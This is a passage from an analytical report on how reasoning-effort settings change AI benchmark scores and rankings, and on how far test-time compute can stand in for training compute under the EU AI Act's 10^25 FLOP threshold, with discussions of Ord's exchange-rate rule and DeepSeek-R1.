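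Part of the reason may be that Artificial Analysis had been replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models already scored close to the maximum. Such a benchmark adds almost the same amount to the score at every setting, so removing it tends to widen the range. The company also added a benchmark of office projects that would take people several weeks and another that requires reasoning across thousands of pages of PDF documents. But it changed the weighting and grading at the same time, so the effect of the new tasks alone is unclear.

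Some of the best-known tests of mathematics and abstract reasoning also now leave little room for scores to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. A higher setting could add at most 2 points to the first score and 0.1 points to the second. Such tests can still reveal that a low setting is weak, but they cannot show whether one top setting is better than another. Two models can also appear to match because both score close to 100 percent, even if they differ widely on harder work.

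Higher effort improves coding and formal reasoning scores considerably when there is room to improve. Opus 5 gained 13 points on Vibe Code Bench between low and high effort. GPT-5.4 gained almost 30 points between the same settings on the chains of logical statements from the previous section, but much less when the researchers reworded the questions.

An older comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a sister benchmark of SWE-bench Lite, showed a smaller gain over a narrower range of settings. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 with 76 percent fewer output tokens. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48 percent fewer output tokens. Opus 4.5 therefore gained 4.3 points from medium to high effort while using about 2.2 times as many tokens.

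The effort setting can change a model's score greatly on long agent tasks. GDPval-AA gives models web access and a command line, then compares their finished work to calculate an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. GPT-5.5 scores 326 points higher at xhigh than at low, which on the standard Elo scale means that its xhigh work would win about 87 percent of direct comparisons. It scores only 14 points higher at xhigh than at high, which corresponds to winning 52 percent, so nearly all of the difference is between low and high.

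An agent can stop early even at a high effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra at max averaged 24 turns, or rounds of the agent loop, per GDPval task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra's GDPval rating was about 45 points below Sol's, even though Astra scored higher on the overall index. Stopping early may have lowered its rating, but the two models also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

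Factual recall should benefit less, because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The available evidence is indirect, since it compares two different models. At max effort, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as its predecessor Fable 5, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, rose only from 65.4 to 67.2 percent. It also attempted more of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Artificial Analysis found that the two effects cancelled out in the benchmark's overall score. On a test of agents handling banking tasks, Fable 5.1 gained 9 points. These results fit the expected pattern, but the models have different weights, so the token count may have had little to do with the gains. Scores for one model at several settings on a pure recall test would be much better evidence.

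Extra reasoning may also help little on questions about images, because a model that misreads a picture reasons from the wrong information. An evaluator who tested effort settings only on text questions could overestimate the gain from a higher setting on images.

### When the top setting is not the best

Opus 5 scored highest on Vibe Code Bench at high effort, and about 1.5 points lower at xhigh and max, which cost much more. Fable 5.1 scored highest on version 5 of the index at xhigh. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small Chinese model, a GDPval-AA rating of 1414 at high and 1388 at max.

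Each of these declines could be chance. The error margins of the two DeepSeek ratings overlap. Artificial Analysis rounds its index scores to whole numbers, so Fable 5.1's apparent one-point drop could be much smaller. The Vibe Code Bench decline is a little more convincing because both settings above high scored lower than high did, but a 1.5-point difference is still weak evidence that the extra reasoning hurt the score. The evidence is clearer that the extra spending didn't improve it.

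Anthropic also found that Fable 5 scored highest below the max setting on Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model first gave max as the best setting, but the company corrected this to high two days after publication. The mistake would have misled anyone trying to reproduce the result, and outsiders could hardly have detected it from the score alone.

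Even so, testing only at max would have lowered Opus 5's score by 1.4 points and Fable 5.1's by one point, while testing only at low would have lowered them by 13 and 12 points.

### Does the setting change the order of models?

Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the index at low, 65 at xhigh and 66 at max, a difference of 8 points between low and max. When it came out, its max score put it first, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 63, Fable 5 at 62, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 at 61 each. It would also have been first with its xhigh score, but its low score would have put it behind all four. The published ranking already mixed settings, since Grok 4.6 ran at high and the others at max.

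An older model at a high effort setting can also match a newer one at a low setting. On the June GDPval-AA leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scored 1467 at xhigh, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1443 at low. With a 24-point lead, GPT-5.2 would be expected to win about 53 percent of comparisons, so the two were practically level. With both at xhigh, GPT-5.5 led by 302 points.

The order of two models can be much steadier when both run at settings with the same label. On version 5 of the index, GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 at each of the five settings, by 5 to 9 points. Astra's score of 52 at medium is also higher than Fable 5.1's best score at any setting, and took about a sixth as many tokens. The order reverses only if Astra runs at low and Fable 5.1 runs at high or above.

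In September, a month or two earlier, Artificial Analysis scored both models at 53 with maximum effort. On an earlier version of the index, Astra also scored 53 at maximum effort but 50 at medium, its default, so at medium it would probably have trailed by 3 points in September. After the index's benchmarks changed, Astra led by 8 points at maximum effort. For this pair, the choice of benchmarks affected the comparison more than raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum did.

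Default settings are a common source of accidental differences. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Astra defaults to medium effort and Opus 5 to high. A tester who ran both at their defaults would be using differently labeled settings, and could easily mistake the result for a difference between the models. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 scores 51 at max, only one point above Astra's score at medium on an index version from the same period.

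Models sometimes change order as the effort setting changes because their score curves cross. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Opus 5 offered the best scores for its cost at the top of the index, but fell just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family at lower effort settings. An evaluator with a large budget per task would have ranked Opus 5 first, while one with a small budget would have preferred a GPT-5.6 model. Neither would have been wrong, because they would have measured different parts of the curves.

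The ranking of the leading models of November 2026 may also change with effort. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index score, 65. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that this result took 275 million output tokens, with each task taking 44 minutes and costing $26.54. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second and reports that OpenAI's models offer the highest score at most levels of cost. In *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the trade publication LeMagIT judges that Fable 5.2 is worthwhile only at high effort and performs less well at medium and low. With less computation per task, the leader could therefore well be an OpenAI model.

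A large lead can hold when the effort setting changes. On FrontierCode, which tests difficult programming tasks and also checks code quality, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* adds that Fable 5 had the highest score of any frontier model even at medium effort. If Opus 4.8 had been the reference model, Fable 5 would have exceeded it at both medium and higher settings.

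Changing the effort setting can also leave the legal result unchanged when the scores are close. Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified at medium effort and exceeded it at high effort. The Act treats matching and exceeding the same, so both settings would have supported the same conclusion on that benchmark. The difficult cases are those where the candidate falls behind at one available setting and catches up at another, as Fable 5.1 did against its four closest rivals.

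### Settings compared with model generations

Model releases in 2026 usually raised the index score by less than the difference between a model's scores at low and max effort. The table compares the two kinds of change, using max-effort scores for successive models. Because the index changed during the year, the figures show the rough scale of these changes rather than an exact ranking.

| Change | Difference in index points | Source |
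|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 4 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 16 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra, low to max | 14 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium to max | 5 | Artificial Analysis |
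| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh to max | 2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low to max (version 5) | 11 | Artificial Analysis |

Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting from default to max adds as many points as replacing it with GPT-6.2 Astra at max. The difference between low and max is almost three times as large, while the difference between xhigh and max is about the same as the gain from a minor update.

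Some successive releases are very close together in both time and score. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, its cheaper companion to Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. In its September test, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6.1 Sol 4 points above GPT-6 Sol and 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol, so those two earlier models were only about one point apart. A provider that tested its candidate at medium effort and its closest competitor at max could therefore make the candidate look at least one release older than it is.

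Neighbouring models from different companies are just as close. In mid-November, the leading scores were 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 57 for both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These six models span 8 points, while the settings of GPT-6 Astra alone span 14. GPT-6 Astra is 8 points behind the leader at max and 22 points behind at low. An assessor would find it much easier to argue that the model "matches" the leader with a gap of 8 points than with a gap of 22, though whether 8 points is close enough is a separate question.

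Fable 5.2 is the main exception to the pattern. At max it scores 16 points more than Fable 5.1, a larger difference than that between Fable 5.1's lowest and highest scores across its effort settings. More reasoning probably explains little of that increase. Fable 5.2 used 2.5 times as many tokens as Fable 5.1 did at xhigh, but raising Fable 5.1 from xhigh to max did not improve its score. A model with better weights can therefore score higher than its predecessor could at any effort setting.

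A model's score with reasoning turned off also helps show how much its weights contribute. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports a score of 45 on version 4.3 of the index, only about 2 points below the 47 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored at max in September, on what appears to be the same version. At max, Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol, so testing Astra only without reasoning would have hidden nearly all of the progress between the two models.

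Developers change how much a model reasons at each effort setting from one generation to the next. GPT-6.1 Sol uses roughly 10 to 30 percent more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol across the settings, and Fable 5.1 at max uses about 70 percent more than Fable 5 at max. Some of the measured progress between generations at the same setting therefore comes from more test-time compute.

On the launch version of the index, Fable 5.1 gained 8 points between low and max while its tokens increased elevenfold, or about 2.3 points per doubling. At that rate, 1.7 times as many tokens would add a little under 2 points. The actual gain from tokens was probably smaller, since the last step from xhigh to max added only one point. Extra tokens might therefore explain roughly a quarter to a half of Fable 5.1's 4-point gain over Fable 5, and better weights might explain the rest. This estimate assumes that Fable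 5 would have responded to more tokens in much the same way. Testing Fable 5 at several settings could check that assumption.

Newer models can do better without more computation. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 at high and at xhigh beat both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 on the index while costing less per task. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, however, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra at max, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. The company traced the loss mainly to a test of questions about software, where GPT-6.2 Sol left out key facts more often. On coding benchmarks like these, changing the effort setting can easily affect a score more than changing the model.

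## How far can test-time compute stand in for training compute?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold works as a filter only if training compute roughly tracks capability. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to max adds more index points than most new releases do, so a model trained with less compute might make up the difference by reasoning for longer. Most estimates imply that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes between one and two orders of magnitude more test-time compute. The figure varies with the task, and the substitution stops working beyond a certain range.

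### Why regulators count training compute

The case for training compute rests on scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict how a model's errors decline as its developer makes it larger and trains it on more data. In the best-known version, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, the expected loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are fitted constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so more compute allows more parameters, more training tokens or both, and the loss falls predictably. A lower loss usually brings better test scores, although this is less reliable for any single skill.

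*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists further practical advantages of using training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a benchmark score requires a trained model. The calculation takes little work, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. More training compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

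Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use the threshold only as an initial filter to choose which models to look at, and then base the developer's obligations on closer evaluation. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

Part of their argument depended on how developers trained models in 2024. They suggested counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much, and at most about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. So even in 2024, a small addition to the FLOP count could come with a large gain in capability.

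### The first exchange rates

The exchange rate between test-time and training compute is how many orders of magnitude of training compute one order of magnitude of test-time compute can replace. For example, if ten times as much training compute adds 10 points to a score and ten times as much test-time compute adds 7, the rate is 0.7.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) made an early measurement of this trade-off using Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by self-play. Before each move, the networks searched through possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a tenfold increase in search replaces about 0.85 orders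 of magnitude of training, or a factor of seven.

The rate is stated in multiples of each kind of compute. Training a network takes vastly more arithmetic than choosing a move, so for a single game, fifteen times the search takes far less compute than ten times the training. Jones was surprised that search and training could replace each other so easily, and suggested that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all positions.

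Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the comparison to language models in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 report for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The report covered five techniques, including search, repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. The table gives their estimates for three kinds of task, in orders of magnitude, and the rate each pair of estimates implies.

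| Kind of task | Extra test-time compute | Training compute saved | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that do not depend on specific facts or narrow skills | 1–2 | about 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Tasks that need reasoning in sequence or split into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 | 0.7–1 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts, such as coding and formal proofs | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0.5–0.8 |

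The rates are similar in all three rows. The main difference is that the substitution extends further for tasks whose answers are easy to check, because a developer can keep making attempts until one passes. For other tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected a single technique to save about one order of magnitude of training compute, and a combination to save two or three at most.

They also repeated Jones's Hex experiment and found that the rate, meaning the orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of search compute replaces, changed with playing strength. Among weak players, replacing one order of magnitude of training took a little more than 1.6 of search, a rate of about 0.6. Among strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training, a rate of about 1.5. Near perfect play, neither could replace the other. Since the rate more than doubled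 within one game, it seems less likely that a single constant covers general-purpose models.

### Ord's rule

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, drew on both studies for a rule of thumb. In his 2025 paper on inference scaling, Ord proposed that

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of test-time compute

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times its usual test-time compute, that is an increase of four orders of magnitude. At a rate of 0.7, its effective training compute would be 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 63 times the EU threshold. At a rate of 0.5 it would be 10^26 FLOP, and at a rate of 1 it would be 10^28 FLOP.

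The rule also works in reverse. If a model took C FLOP to train and the rate is r, the multiple of test-time compute it needs to reach an effective 10^25 FLOP is

(10^25 / C)^(1/r)

The threshold is 2.86 times the training compute of a model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. To make up the difference at a rate of 0.7, the model needs 2.86^(1/0.7), or about 4.5, times its usual test-time compute. It needs about 8 times at a rate of 0.5 and about 3 times at a rate of 1. The table adds two models trained with less compute.

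| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple needed at rate 0.5 | At rate 0.7 | At rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 27 | 10 |
| 10^23 | 10,000 | 720 | 100 |

The choice of rate hardly matters for a model just below the threshold, because a reasoning mode can easily make answers ten times as long, which is enough at any of the three rates. For the model trained with 10^23 FLOP, whether longer answers are enough depends almost entirely on the rate, and the larger multiples of test-time compute exceed what Villalobos and Atkinson thought most tasks could use.

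An evaluator could use 10,000 times as much compute per answer for a few questions. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters. A 500-token answer would take about 9 × 10^13 FLOP, and 10,000 times as much would be 9 × 10^17. About a million answers using that much compute would match the compute used to train the model. A provider could not serve the public this way, which is why Ord thought the danger would begin with a small number of important tasks. Each of these answers would also take 5 million tokens, too many for most context windows. The tokens would have to come from separate attempts or several agents, which would raise the checking problems described earlier.

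#### What the rule takes as its baseline

Ord's "effective 10^26.8" describes a model about as capable as a conventional one pre-trained with that much compute and answering at ordinary length. A current reasoning model with the same training compute would be more capable, because it also gains from reasoning for longer.

Suppose that the leading model took 10^26 FLOP to train and that its developer also multiplies its test-time compute by 10,000. Under the rule, the leader reaches the equivalent of 10^28.8 FLOP. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP reaches 10^26.8, so it is still two orders of magnitude behind, as it was before either developer added any reasoning. The rule can therefore show that a model has passed the level legislators meant the threshold to catch when they drafted it, before reasoning models existed, but not that the model matches today's frontier.

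The rule also needs a baseline for the multiple. A conventional chatbot's usual answer length can serve as one, but a model trained to reason at five effort settings has no usual length. Counting from low effort instead of medium gives a larger multiple, and so a higher effective compute, for the same run.

### Why one rate cannot hold for every task

The exchange rate between test-time and training compute is the number of points gained from ten times the test-time compute, divided by the number gained from ten times the training compute. GPT-6 Astra's index score rises by about 36 points per tenfold increase in tokens between low and medium effort, but by about 11 between medium and max. If extra training compute added the same number of points in both ranges, the exchange rate between medium and max would be less than a third of the rate between low and medium.

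How well test-time compute substitutes for training compute also depends on task difficulty. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and a reward function picks one. In this model, drawing more candidates beats adding training data when the task is easy enough and the reward function is accurate, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The analysis is too simplified to give a rate for real systems, but it suggests that substitution may be weakest on the hard tasks that separate leading AI models from the rest.

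How well test-time compute can replace training compute also depends on the form of the question. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared small models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning with models trained to answer directly. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter direct-answer model needed a fifth as much training compute as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model to reach similar accuracy. The reasoning models' outputs were about 10 to 15 times as long on multiple-choice tasks, and the gain in accuracy was too small to justify the extra computation. On open-ended tasks that required reasoning, the reasoning models came close to the best accuracy available for the computation used, and sometimes reached it.

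The way a developer spends its training budget matters as well. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

In this formula, k is the number of attempts, and the loss now reflects the chance that at least one of them succeeds. The researchers fixed both the training compute and the test-time compute. One attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters uses as much compute as ten by a model with 7 billion, so smaller models get more attempts. After fitting the formula to 106 small models, the researchers found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then trained models of this kind, which beat models of the conventional size at the same training and test-time compute. Much of the advantage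 remained after fine-tuning.

Two models with the same training compute can gain very different amounts from extra test-time compute if only one developer planned for it. The size of this effect at the frontier is uncertain. Every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for 10^25 FLOP are a long extrapolation. The experiment also counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes a checker that can always pick out the correct answer.

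### An estimate from reasoning models

Ord's rule rests on studies that predate reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on Artificial Analysis's test results and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants a treaty prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so it has an interest in whether compute thresholds still work.

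Ruiloba Portilla sorted models into bands by training compute and compared how many tokens each band needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute. Each extra order of test-time compute therefore replaced about 0.7 orders of training compute, the same rate as Ord's.

The token counts given for that result do not quite match it. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which gives a rate of about 0.86. Both rates fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected, so the discrepancy does not overturn the conclusion, but it makes the second digit of any rate uncertain.

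Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses less compute per token. If both models followed the Chinchilla rule, the one with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, and generating 14 times as many tokens with it would take only about 4.5 times the FLOP. In practice, the difference in compute per token can be much smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

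A more serious weakness is that the bands mix models from different companies and dates. If the models with more training compute also had better data or newer methods, some of the benefit credited to compute came from those. The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them together. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. These gains are estimated from only two effort settings per model, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

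Ruiloba Portilla concludes that test-time compute replaces training compute most effectively on harder and longer tasks. The gpt-oss results suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each step up in reasoning on hard benchmarks, extra reasoning widens the gap between the models on those benchmarks, and the smaller model can catch up only on easier ones.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

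DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the usual example of a model below the threshold that caught up with the frontier. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Caparelli Piochi takes this as evidence that training compute no longer reliably predicts what a deployed model can do.

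The compute figure is sound. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that the first phase of reinforcement learning added 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That estimate assumed 64 answers per question, but DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 16.

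The GPU time reported for *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the reasoning stages added less compute. They took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.7 million for pre-training. If the chips did the same amount of arithmetic per hour in both, the reasoning stages added about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total close to 3.5 × 10^24. Even if reinforcement learning used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the total would be about 4.5 × 10^24, less than half the threshold.

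The evidence that R1 roughly matched o1 is also fairly strong. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish comparisons that favour their own models. No released model overtook o1 in Epoch AI's index of general capability until March 2025, so R1 had roughly matched the best model then available.

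But OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute. The comparison shows that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matched the released frontier, but not how much training compute R1 had to make up for, so we can't use it to estimate how much test-time compute replaces a given amount of training compute. Longer reasoning was also only one of several possible reasons for R1's success.

#### Better algorithms

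DeepSeek's V3 was already unusually good for its training compute before DeepSeek trained it to reason at length, which produced R1. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to improvements in V3's architecture, and perhaps to better data. Neither depends on longer answers, so R1 would have been strong for its training compute even at low reasoning effort.

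#### Reasoning training and longer reasoning

Separating the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning requires scores for a reasoning model and its base model at known token counts. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord did this for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, assuming that its base was the version of Sonnet 3.5 released in October 2024. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and read off the score at the base model's token count. The gap between that score and the base model's own score is the effect of the training at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer.

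| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had credited training with about half of the improvement. They compared the base model to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off, but even then Sonnet wrote about twice as much as the base model, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from longer output. Ord's correction is convincing, although the split may be different for R1.

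The shares can also be misleading because the two effects depend on each other. Sonnet 3.7 could use chains up to 30 times as long only because reinforcement learning had trained it to. Giving the base model 30 times as many tokens would not have added 45 points. Raising the token limit of an older model below the threshold therefore does not turn it into a model like R1. The older model first needs reasoning training, though for R1 this took only about 5 percent as much processor time as pre-training.

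The combined effect fits Ord's rule surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that a conventional model would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match an early reasoning model on GPQA, MATH and mock AIME. With 30 times as many tokens, the rule predicts a gain of 0.7 × 1.48 orders of magnitude, or about tenfold. Both figures describe mathematics and science questions, which suit long reasoning, so their agreement is little evidence about other work.

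#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If R1 had learned to reason from o1's answers, part of its ability would come from OpenAI's computation, which the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would not include. DeepSeek denied distilling OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one outside researcher found the denial convincing. Another, Lewis Tunstall, could not completely rule out distillation but said that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that reinforcement learning alone was enough.

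Distillation is still a way around a compute threshold. Late in R1's development, before a final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by an earlier reasoning version. Epoch AI estimated that the fine-tuning took negligible compute and noted that a limited set of reasoning samples can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. Caparelli Piochi treats distillation as a separate problem, since a small model can gain ability from a larger one without using more test-time compute.

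### Why the frontier tends to stay ahead

Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from longer reasoning among models from every half-year examined. In most of these periods, the model that used the most tokens did not have the best score. However, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time.

Stronger base models also make better use of reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and a weak model rarely produces any on hard questions. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise limits the substitution, often to a few orders of magnitude, beyond which adding more of one kind of compute helps less and less. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may therefore never reach the effective 10^26.8 FLOP that the rule predicts,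 except where attempts are easy to check.

Leading developers also increase training and test-time compute together. GPT-5 was an exception. *AI software progress* reports that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, but Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this. Epoch AI's capability index for the best models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A developer below the threshold therefore has to catch up with rivals who are also using test-time compute.

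These replies are persuasive about how models rank against each other, but less so as a defense of a fixed compute threshold. If every developer lets its models reason for longer, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP stays behind one trained with 10^26, but both become much more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they chose the threshold.

### How much the correlation has weakened

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. It names test-time compute as one cause, alongside training data written by other models and training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned the study from outside experts and published it, but the study does not state the Commission's position. Heim,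 a leading defender of compute thresholds, co-wrote it.

The study supports the finding mainly with examples. In one, fine-tuning that used about 2 percent of the original training compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best available indicator before deployment, because the later techniques seem to work only after enough pre-training. They say compute weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single task.

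The growth of reinforcement learning has made training FLOP counts harder to interpret. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, infers that matching a given gain from test-time compute takes twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. Yet the early increases added little to total training compute, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, ten times as much reinforcement learning lets the new model match the old one with about a third of the tokens, but a regulator would see only a 9 percent increase in training FLOP, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training figure.

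Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this ratio rests on little data and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Both points are fair. Ord's slopes come mostly from one company's charts of one kind of test, so they are better evidence that the two kinds of training compute differ in value than they are of the size of the difference.

Data on models that come close to the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP are scarce because few leading developers disclose their training compute. The most useful figure on how quickly such models catch up comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the smallest training compute of any model that has reached each score on Artificial Analysis's index. This minimum falls about 60-fold (1.76 orders of magnitude) a year. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite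 earlier estimates of algorithmic progress of between two and six times a year.

At MIRI's rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a score that first took 10^26 FLOP about seven months earlier. The estimate depends on subjective weights for the different score levels. It also combines the effects of better algorithms, longer reasoning and distillation, so it does not isolate the contribution of test-time compute. If the estimate is roughly right, models below the threshold can match the previous year's frontier, and a small lag in training methods affects how they compare with the frontier more than a small difference in FLOP does.

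## Does inference computation count toward the 10^25 threshold, and should it?

As the Commission interprets the Act, most of the computation spent generating text for training counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the computation spent answering users does not, however long the model reasons.

### What the Commission counts

Article 51(2) applies the threshold to the "cumulative" computation used in training. Under Recital 111, this includes computation for everything meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data written by a model). The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines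 do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which they call inclusion by default. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The table compares the two approaches.

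| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning that the model learns from | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts that the developer discards | Counts | Unclear |
| Private synthetic data from another model | Counts | Does not count if reusable |
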